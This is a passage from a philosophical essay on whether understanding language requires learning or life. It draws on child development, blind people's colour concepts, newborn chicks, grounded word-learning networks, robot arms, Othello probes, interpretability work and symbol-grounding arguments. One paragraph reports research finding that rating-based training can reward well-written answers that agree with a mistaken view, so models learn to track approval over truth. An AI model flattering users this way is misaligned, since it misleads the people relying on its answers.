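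Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) tested something closer to meaning by teaching new verbs to 36 children aged between two and two and a half. The children learned the verbs from an adult in the room or on a video call, but not from a recording of an adult on a call with another child. They could therefore learn through a screen if the person on it responded to them. The timing of responses seems to matter even before children can talk. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, nine-month-olds changed their babbling to resemble their mothers' speech when the mothers answered it, but not when the mothers' responses came at unrelated times.

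*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* goes further, claiming that children can't acquire a language from television at all. One piece of evidence is a case that Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described in 1981. Jim, a hearing child of deaf parents, had heard English mainly on television. Before he was four, he knew plenty of English words but put them together oddly, and he improved quickly once an adult began to talk with him regularly. His case supports the view that conversation is important for learning grammar. But he did learn words, which is some evidence against the claim that meaning requires a responsive partner.

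All of this is evidence about how human children learn. A child may need a partner to hold its attention or show it which of the things in view a word refers to. A machine whose attention never lapsed, and which could replay the same scene a thousand times, might not need that help.

### Colour without sight

If understanding depended on learning through particular senses, people blind from birth should have great difficulty with words for what only sight reveals. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). When they asked her, at about three, to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands. Sighted children of the same age tilted their heads back, even when blindfolded. Kelli also distinguished looking from touching. When told to touch something but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it without exploring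 it. She had worked out that looking is a way of finding out about things, and she applied the word to exploring with her hands.

Colour is harder for blind people to learn about because they can't feel it. Yet *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about why things have the colours they do. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people about unfamiliar objects. Both groups thought that two natural things of the same kind were more likely to share a colour than two household gadgets of the same kind. They couldn't have relied only on memorised facts such as "bananas are yellow", because the researchers had made up the objects.

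Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people store some of this knowledge differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar two named colours were. The similarity was reflected in the activity of a visual area in sighted people and of areas associated with language in blind people. However, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no especially large differences anywhere in the cortex when blind and sighted people compared words like "flash" and "sparkle".

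Blind people's knowledge does have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues on the appearance of animals. Blind and sighted people both said that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people said that bears are larger than cows. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

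A person who has never seen also doesn't know what red looks like. John Locke wrote in 1690 about a blind man who thought he had understood scarlet and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. If understanding "red" includes knowing how red looks, people who have never seen understand the word only partly. But they can use it correctly, reason with it and explain it, so most of what we ordinarily call understanding the word can't require experiencing red.

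None of this counts against the learning requirement, since blind people also learned about colour, but from what other people said instead of from what they saw. The evidence does count against the idea that each word needs its own sensory training, but it doesn't show that a learner could do without senses altogether. Kelli could hear, touch and move around, and she lived with people who used words like "look" in situations she shared with them. Someone learning from text alone would have none of that.

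### Newborn chicks and newborn babies

Chicks can walk and see within hours of hatching, so researchers can control everything they have seen before a test. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and showed them two animations made only of dots, one in which the dots moved like points on a walking hen and one in which they moved at random. The chicks tended to approach the hen, although they had never seen anything move before the test.

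In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara tested whether chicks know anything about hidden objects. Each chick first came to treat an object as its mother. The object then disappeared, and the chick saw two screens, only one of which was tall or wide enough to hide the object. The chicks usually went to the screen that could have hidden it, although they had never seen one thing go behind another.

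Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people also begin life with "core knowledge" of a few subjects, including objects, number and other people's actions. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) played sounds to babies less than five days old in groups of a fixed size, such as four syllables at a time. The babies, who were too young to have learned to count, then looked longer at pictures with that number of shapes than at pictures with three times as many or a third as many.

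Human babies may still have to learn some things that chicks know at once. When a rod moves back and forth behind a block, four-month-olds treat its two visible ends as one object, but Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) found that newborns treated them as two. Chicks raised with a partly hidden triangle prefer a whole triangle to a fragment soon after hatching. The newborns might have seen too poorly to follow the rod's movement, since newborns did better in later studies that used a different kind of motion.

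Turing's blank notebook is therefore a poor description of a chick, and probably of a child. Whether the learning requirement survives depends on what counts as understanding. If a chick that picks the right screen understands, however dimly, that a large thing can't hide behind a small one, individual learning isn't necessary for all understanding. The chick's choice depends on how the size of the missing object compares with the size of each screen, so it seems to be more than the useful reflex that a defender of the requirement could call it.

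These animals do not refute history-based theories that include evolution. The chick has no relevant experience of its own, but its ancestors survived among objects that hid other objects. On Millikan's account, that history could be enough to give its inner states their functions.

Nobody is born knowing Chinese, however. The sounds and characters for "hamburger" are arbitrary and vary between communities, so evolution could not have supplied them. Every person who understands Chinese therefore had to learn it, but this doesn't imply that understanding *consists* in having learned. An engineer could in principle build the connections in, as evolution did for the chick. Whether the resulting system would understand Chinese is the same question as in the case of the lucky network, and studies of children can't answer it.

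### Linking words with sensors

Because the man in Searle's room gets only characters, many critics think the remedy is to let a program associate words with things. The computer scientists Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt claimed in 2002 that programs had already done this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes for a person in conversation *necessarily* understands. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer could meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they thought the evidence for it was overwhelming.

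Simon and Eisenstadt relied on a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The extension of "dog" is all the dogs there are. Its intension is whatever determines which things count as dogs, such as a set of tests that dogs pass and cats fail. They held that to understand a word is to use its intension, and they discussed three actual programs that they believed did so. They thought a program acquires intensions by using its sensors to link words to the things they stand for. They also thought it easier to show that a machine understands than that a person does, because every step of a program can be inspected.

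They were right that the dispute can't progress without some test for understanding, but their test makes the conclusion rather easy to reach. A supermarket scanner associates a pattern of stripes with a tin of soup, and a sorting machine can apply a reliable test for ripe tomatoes, yet hardly anyone would say that either understands what soup or a tomato is. Searle would add that inspecting a program's steps is what convinces him that it understands nothing.

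Much also depends on whether a programmer or the machine made the connection. Beal (1999) observed that a popular approach in AI is to credit a robot with understanding its sensors if it avoids bumping into walls, but to leave people to specify what its internal assertions mean. If a programmer decides that a certain number stands for a wall, the number's meaning seems derived, like that of a shopping list. Machines that form their own connections between words and what they sense are therefore more interesting.

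### One child's head camera

The best-known attempt to do this with a real child's experience is a network that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It learned from the recordings of an Australian boy called Sam, who wore a head-mounted camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports that his recordings total 221 hours of video, about a quarter of it transcribed. Vong's team used 61 hours, from which they took about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 utterances spoken to him.

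One part of their model turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same with the words Sam heard at that moment. At first the lists are unrelated. Training adjusts the weights so that a frame's list becomes similar to the list for the words heard with it and dissimilar to the lists for words heard at other moments. Nobody tells the model that "ball" names the round thing, but if people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" should become more like the lists for frames with balls in them.

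In the test, the model gets a word and four frames from Sam's recordings and picks the frame whose list is most similar to the word's. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled which frames went with which utterances before training, accuracy fell to about chance, so the model had learned from what Sam saw and heard together.

The model did much worse on pictures from outside Sam's surroundings. When the researchers tested it on single objects against a white background, using only words from its training, it scored about 35%. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) also describes this performance as relatively weak. By contrast, a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a ball in a picture book, even if it looks unlike any ball at home.

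Later researchers tested whether the result depended on one boy and tried to improve on it. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data from Sam and two other children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, so the first result was not peculiar to Sam. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) also uses recordings from all three children and trains on video clips and conversations with several turns as well as single images.

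Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, think that part of the difficulty is in the recordings. Parents don't speak all the time, and when they name something, it may be out of view or hard to pick out among other things. A model that looks for separate objects before trying to match them with words beat Vong's original by 2.6 percentage points on images from Sam's recordings. The gain is small, but the approach fits the research on newborns, because the learner starts with some grasp of objects before it is given any words.

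The network shows that a child's ordinary experience contains enough information to connect some nouns with what they name, even for a learner without needs, feelings or living cells. It doesn't show that children learn this way. The network received speech already divided into written words, and it processed the frames as thousands of separate pictures. It also couldn't act, whereas Sam could roll the ball, lose it under the sofa and ask for it back.

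### A robot arm and coloured blocks

Developmental robotics tries to give machines experience more like Sam's. Some researchers show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. Jun Tani's group in Okinawa has worked on whole sentences, which are harder. Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network on the movements of a robot arm to study compositionality in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Compositionality lets anyone who understands "move red left" and "grasp blue" also understand "move blue left".

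The arm handled five-centimetre blocks in five colours. It could grasp a block, move it in one of four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow one. These eight actions and five colours made 40 commands, and the researchers recorded ten examples of each. The network received the video, the arm's joint angles and the words, and learned to predict all three together. The researchers left some commands out of the training to see whether the network could work them out from the others.

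One test was whether the trained network could produce the right sentence when given a recording of the arm carrying out a command it had never been taught.

| Commands in the set | Commands in training | Correct sentences for new commands |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 71.0% |
| 40 | 24 | 67.9% |
| 40 | 16 | 51.7% |
| 9 | 7 | 59.0% |
| 9 | 6 | 56.0% |
| 9 | 3 | 41.0% |

With 32 commands in training, the network did almost as well on new commands as on familiar ones with the blocks in new positions, where it scored 72.5%. Picking one of 40 commands at random would be right 2.5% of the time. The network did better on new combinations when it had more colours and actions to learn from. Its internal patterns for the different actions were also arranged in much the same way for each colour. This is evidence that it had to some extent separated "red" from "move left" instead of memorising whole sentences.

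It still got more than a quarter of the sentences wrong, even for commands it had practised. When it planned a movement from a new command, its usual mistake was choosing the wrong colour or action. These plans were only predictions of the arm's movements and the resulting video. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues didn't run them on the real arm, because each plan took several minutes to compute and the video was so coarse that a one-pixel error could put the gripper several centimetres off.

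The arm didn't learn by trying things out either. An ordinary hand-written program moved it during the recordings, and the network learned to reproduce the results. The arm gave the network a body of sorts, but the network had no one to talk to, which the researchers call a major limitation, and its learning was barely divided into stages. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes robots that learn from actions they choose themselves. That is closer to how a toddler learns about blocks, though other people also respond to what the toddler does.

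### More symbols, or a connection with the world?

Searle would say that these machines understand no more than the robot with the room in its skull. A camera sends a computer only numbers, and if the man in the room received those numbers, or the angles of the robot arm's joints, along with his Chinese characters, he would have no better idea of what "ball" means.

This is true of the man, but his ignorance has already turned out to be poor evidence about a system he only helps to run. A child's brain also receives only signals, in the form of pulses from the eyes and hands, and a neuron that receives one of these pulses can't distinguish a ball from a balloon. If such signals can't contribute to meaning because they have no meaning of their own, children can't learn what balls are. Searle would reply that a child's brain has causal powers that turn the pulses into conscious experience,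 but the objection then depends on his claim about the brain and is no longer about sensors.

History-based theories require the right kind of connection between an inner state and the world, and a past that explains that connection. The signals don't have to arrive with a meaning. Sam's network has something like this connection and past. Its list for "ball" is similar to its lists for frames with balls because real balls reflected light into Sam's camera while his parents talked about them. This would still be true if the man in the room did all the arithmetic. The case fits Dretske's early idea that a learning period determines what a word means. It also avoids Fodor's complaint that nobody can say when the period ends, since engineers know exactly when they stop training.

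Fodor's other complaint still applies. The network's list for "ball" might be about balls, or about round patches of colour like those in one house in Australia. The network does poorly on white backgrounds, which makes the second reading hard to dismiss. Children can settle such questions by acting, for example by finding that a balloon that looks like a ball doesn't bounce like one.

Both machines fall short of the standard set in Dretske's later theory. A rat's inner state acquires its function because relying on it brings the rat food. Nothing good or bad happens to Sam's network when it picks the wrong frame, and the robot arm gains nothing by putting green on blue. Their training rewards accurate matching or prediction because engineers wanted that. The imaginary robot rat that learns to find its charger would meet Dretske's standard better, although it knows no words. Nobody seems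 to have built a machine that learns a rich language while looking after itself, but the obstacle is an engineering one, and the theory doesn't require the machine to be alive.

Suppose someone built such a robot, and it spent several years learning to talk among people. Its makers could then copy its weights into a new robot of the same design. The copied network would presumably keep whatever meanings the original had, so the new robot should understand "put the red block on the green one" if the first does, even though it has not gone through those years of learning. Anything that understands a language might then need developmental learning somewhere in its history, but not necessarily in its own lifetime.

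## What networks trained on text show

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Nobody writes its rules for handling words, so it tests the learning claim in a way that Searle's rule book could not. It has not spent years learning to talk among people, but it learns from text written by people who have.

*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2025) divides the history of language software into three stages. Until the late 1980s, experts mostly wrote the rules by hand, as Schank's group did. Researchers then built systems that learned from examples, but each system did only one job, such as translating Spanish into English. The third stage is large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text and can each do many jobs.

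Gómez-Rodríguez explains prediction with its simplest form, a table of word counts. In a million-word collection of Spanish, the phrase "unidos de" occurs 13 times. The next word is "Norteamérica" seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" once, so a program using the table would continue with "Norteamérica" 54% of the time. The table can't continue phrases that aren't in the collection, and nearly all long phrases are missing because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 sequences of ten words. A language model uses a network instead of the table. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next word more probable, and the network can then continue sentences that nobody has written before.

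### A Turing test that models passed

In the game that Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 students and 158 online participants, who took turns in the two human roles (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). Each game lasted up to five minutes. The interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written rules, 23% of the time, so they weren't guessing. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

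Searle does not have to count this as understanding, since he had already supposed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. Defenders of the learning claim also have reason for caution, because the result depended heavily on the instructions. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time when it was instructed just to convince them that it was human. The weights were the same both times, so the higher score surely didn't come from a better understanding of English.

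Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. He and Jones regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, so we need to look inside a network to find out what it has learned.

### Finding a board inside a network

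A network's states might track the things a text describes, or only which words tend to appear together. Even if they track things in the world, they may not have the function of representing them. In Dretske's example, a compass needle tracks north but has the function of indicating north only once someone gives it that function.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied tracking with the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, but a written record of a game lists only the squares where the players moved.

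Li's team trained a network to predict the next move from 20 million such lists, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. On new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games. The team also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

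The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal numbers. At best it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so Li's team tested whether this information affected the predictions. They altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network continue. It now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the network's internal representation of the board helps to cause its predictions.

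*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black and white. This made the network's record of the board easier to read and change, since simple arithmetic on its internal numbers could control its predictions.

The network learned more than which moves usually follow which. But a program had generated its 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so nobody had played them on a physical board. Li's team also trained a network on about 140,000 games from Othello championships. That network made illegal moves 5% of the time, and the probe misread at least 9% of its squares, so it represented the board less accurately than the network trained on random games. Tracking the structure of a game seems to require many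 examples but no contact with physical discs.

### Opposites in three languages, and planets without gravity

Words are much less tightly connected to the world than Othello moves are to the board. But Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the arrangement of language models' patterns for colour words partly matched the arrangement of the colours in a standard colour chart. Like blind people, the models had apparently learned something about colour from what people say.

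*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out some of its answers. The researchers used "features", patterns of activity that they could match with recognisable ideas. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features became active each time. Features for smallness and for opposites activated one for largeness, and other features put the result into the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" in each language.

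In the Chinese Room, Searle understands "hamburger" and handles the corresponding Chinese character, but nothing in his head connects the two. In Claude, by contrast, the English and Chinese words for "small" lead to partly the same internal states, so the shared states are not tied to particular characters. Searle could reply that the model has merely matched words from different languages that play similar roles in text. The evidence is also limited. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

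Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the future positions of planets very accurately. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star depends on their masses and the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces. But the forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

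The network had still learned something about the planets. Kepler knew about planets, and not only about words, when he worked out that they move in ellipses, almost eighty years before Newton published the law that explains why. Vafa's team also found that when networks trained on Othello learned to report the board, they often got discs wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. This suggests that a network tracks as much of the world as its predictions require and may ignore the rest. Researchers have not settled how much of the world a network needs to track to predict language. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has one section on the evidence for such "world models" and another on the evidence against them.

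### A dictionary, an octopus and a library

Even if a network captured everything that text reveals about the world, its states might still not be *about* the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued for this in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone who already knew another language, though codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient languages, and impossible for someone learning a first language, because each definition would lead only to more meaningless characters. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, such as the ability to recognize by sight the things they name.

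Only a small share of words may have to be learned from something other than text. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) calculated that someone who already knew roughly 1% of the words in a dictionary could learn the rest from the definitions. So the dictionary argument is an objection only to learning a language entirely from text. A network that connected a small vocabulary with what its camera recorded might learn the rest by reading.

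The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what one of the speakers will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It does well at small talk. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

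Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have far more to learn from than the octopus did, since people have written a great deal about both. So the octopus's failure is a poor guide to what a model trained on text can do. Bender and Koller can still say that better predictions are not understanding, but this makes their argument much more like Searle's, which never depended on the room giving wrong answers.

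In 2023 Bender set the argument in the National Library of Thailand. You don't know Thai, and someone has removed every book with pictures or with any writing in another language. You can study the remaining books for as long as you like. Bender thinks you would get better at recognizing what Thai looks like without ever learning what it means. This may underestimate a determined reader. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a Bronze Age Greek script, in 1952 without a translation to work from, partly by guessing that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. But Ventris knew what towns were and suspected that the texts would mention them. A network starts with random weights and has no such knowledge, so Bender's analogy, if anything, makes the network's task look easier than it is.

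### Words that refer because other people's do

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell the two apart. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell "elm", it would refer to nothing. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model may be more like Putnam than like the ant. The model learns from text whose history leads back through its writers to actual elms, and it uses the word as it does because of that history.

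This is a good answer to the objection that a model can't talk about elms because it has never seen a tree. It might even explain how a model's words could refer to the right things if its internal states were only about text. But it doesn't show that the model understands what it says. By the same reasoning, a character that Searle hands out of the room could refer to hamburgers because Chinese speakers have long used it that way, but he still wouldn't know what it meant.

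It is also uncertain whether a model can inherit reference. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought that someone who picks up a name from another speaker must *intend* to use it for the same thing. A parrot that says "elm" presumably has no such intention, and it is unclear whether a language model does.

### Predicting text and being right

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's own states can be about the world. They set two conditions, much like those of Dretske and Millikan. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet both conditions without a body or a camera.

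The first condition is not enough by itself, because the use of a word has many causes. Müller points out that uses of "gold" are causally linked to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires training to select one of these links, so it matters what the training rewards.

Suppose that when people name Australia's capital in writing, they write Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%. Training a network to predict this text pushes it towards the same proportions, because that gives the text as a whole the highest probability. Each time the text has Sydney, training makes the network more likely to output Sydney. If training instead rewards only true answers, the probability of Canberra rises towards 100%. The network then outputs Canberra because Canberra is the capital, just as Dretske's rat pushes the flap because its inner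 state indicated food.

Correction for truth can therefore give a state the job of tracking facts even where people write falsehoods. But training on prediction alone may be enough in many cases. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet eyes have the job of detecting light because that is how they help organisms survive and reproduce. Similarly, training shaped the Othello network to track the board because this helped it predict moves. A language model might track capital cities for the same reason. Fodor's disjunction problem arises again here, because it is hard to tell whether such a state helped by tracking the cities or by tracking what people write about them, which is usually correct.

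Companies usually train their models further after the prediction stage. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which aren't always true. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with a mistaken view over correct ones. So this method can give a state in the model the function of tracking approval.

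When a network is rewarded for succeeding at a task, it is harder for it to earn the reward by pleasing people. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model partly by rewarding it for solving mathematical problems correctly and writing programs that passed tests. Whether a program works does not depend on what people say about it. This kind of training gives us more reason to think that a network's states are about programs, but little more reason to think that its word "hamburger" is about hamburgers.

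Things in the world could shape models' states more directly as models act more. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt what they do. If a model ordered lunches and its weights changed according to what arrived, hamburgers would help shape its states more directly than text about them does.

### Two worlds with the same statistics

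Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that learning from text can never settle what a model's words are about:

1. A community has a set of concepts, a word for each of them, and a table of how likely each word is in any context.
2. A community in a very different world, perhaps one of intelligent ants, could have equally many concepts but share none of ours.
3. Its table of probabilities could be the same as ours.
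4. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, it could also use the same words as us.
5. A language model learns only the words and the table, so it can't tell which of the two worlds its words are about.
6. The model therefore doesn't understand them.

The third step needs more support than Nissani gives it. He relies on the principle that whatever exists is possible, but our table's existence shows only that creatures with our concepts can have it, not that creatures with completely different concepts could too.

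In number scrabble, a game that Herbert Simon described, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. In a grid with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle row and 4, 3, 8 in the bottom row, every line of three adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. If both games used the same nine symbols, a network trained on lists of random legal moves couldn't determine whether the symbols stood for squares or for numbers.

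A whole language has a far more distinctive structure. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) worked with networks that turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, much as Sam's network did with words. Different networks produce very different lists for the same text. Jha's team trained a program to translate one network's lists into another's without giving it any examples of lists that came from the same text. In the best case, it correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled lists. The pattern of similarities among the texts was apparently enough to identify each one.

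This makes it very unlikely that a language about a wholly different world would have the same statistics as ours. Nissani says his argument needs such a language only to be possible, however improbable, and Jha's result doesn't rule that out. The result also doesn't show that the lists are about anything outside the text. Two maps of London match because the city shaped both, and Jha's networks learned from text about the same world, but no one could tell from a match alone which city or world that is.

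The more serious problem for Nissani is that his argument seems to apply to people too. He thinks people escape the ambiguity because they learn concepts as well as words. But a brain learns its concepts from nerve signals, and a different world could in principle produce the same signals. If a person's concepts are about our world because our world caused the signals, then a model's words could be about our world because people in it wrote the text. Nissani also thinks current models lack anything like our set of concepts, which he connects with brain cells that each respond to one person or thing in many forms. The features Claude uses for "small" in three languages make this harder to believe.

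His argument does show that word statistics without history don't determine what words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that, as can Coelho Mollo and Millière, because both pairs rely on history too.

### Signals that agents invent

If success can give a state its function, machines might develop meaningful signals without any human text. Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, had robots play games in which one robot named an object and another had to identify it. When they succeeded, they became more likely to use the same name again. In 2008 Steels claimed that researchers had solved the problem of how a machine's symbols get their meaning.

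Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, describes a simpler case. Two simulated agents start in corners of a five-by-five grid and must both be at a treasure at the same time. Neither can see the other, but each can send one of four signals at every step. They get points for succeeding and lose points for taking longer. Agents that developed their own signals needed 28.7 steps on average, while agents that used signals Zhang had defined needed 43.2. Zhang suggests that the invented signals get meaning from their role in the agents' successes, which might answer Searle.

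The experiment only weakly supports this. Both agents could see the treasure, so they could have walked straight to it and waited there without sending any signals. That would have taken at most eight steps. At least one measurement must also be wrong, because Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the invented signals, and the entropy of four signals can't exceed two bits.

Success in communicating doesn't guarantee that signals mean what we might expect, either. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni (2018) studied agents that had learned to signal to each other about photographs. The agents could still succeed when the researchers gave them random noise to signal about, so their signals apparently didn't stand for the animals or objects pictured.

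Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, raises a more basic objection to Steels. The robots succeed at a task that people chose, so Müller asks "'success' to whom?" He thinks a system needs goals before its symbols can be right or wrong. The same question applies to a language model, which loses nothing if it says Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Whether this matters depends on what gives a state its function. If selection is enough, as Millikan thinks, a signal can have a function because training kept it when it worked, even if the agents don't care about the outcome. If a function must serve the system's own interests, no state of these machines has one. Müller notes that plants have goals but no meaningful symbols, so goals aren't enough for meaning, though they may still be necessary.

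### What a defender of the biological requirement would say

Defenders of the biological requirement can accept all these results. They might say that the Othello network contains numbers that match a board and Claude has states that match several words for "small", but neither understands anything because neither is alive. Müller reports a similar view from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who hold that systems like Steels's have no desires because they have no life to lose. Thompson would agree that nothing can matter to such a machine.

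Other defenders would stress consciousness. Müller counts the *experience* of understanding as part of understanding, and thinks that robots like Steels's don't address the problem of experience. A probe that finds a representation of the board in a network can't show that the network experiences anything. Searle would add that a person could do all the network's arithmetic by hand without knowing that it was about Othello.

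These replies don't depend on how well the networks perform, so the networks' mistakes can't support the biological requirement. Even if the next network learned Newton's law perfectly, a defender of that requirement would still deny that it understood gravity. The orbit experiment is evidence against the claim that today's training methods produce good models of the world, but it doesn't test whether the learner has to be alive.

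Living people wrote the text used to train current language models, rated the models' answers and decided what would count as success. A defender of the biological requirement could argue that any meaning in the network may therefore be borrowed from those people. But children also get their words from other people, who correct them and decide what counts as speaking properly, and we don't conclude that children understand nothing. If a network's states depend on living people for their meaning, then life was necessary somewhere in the network's history. The biological requirement is a claim about the thing that understands, so its defenders still have to show that the network itself would need to be alive.
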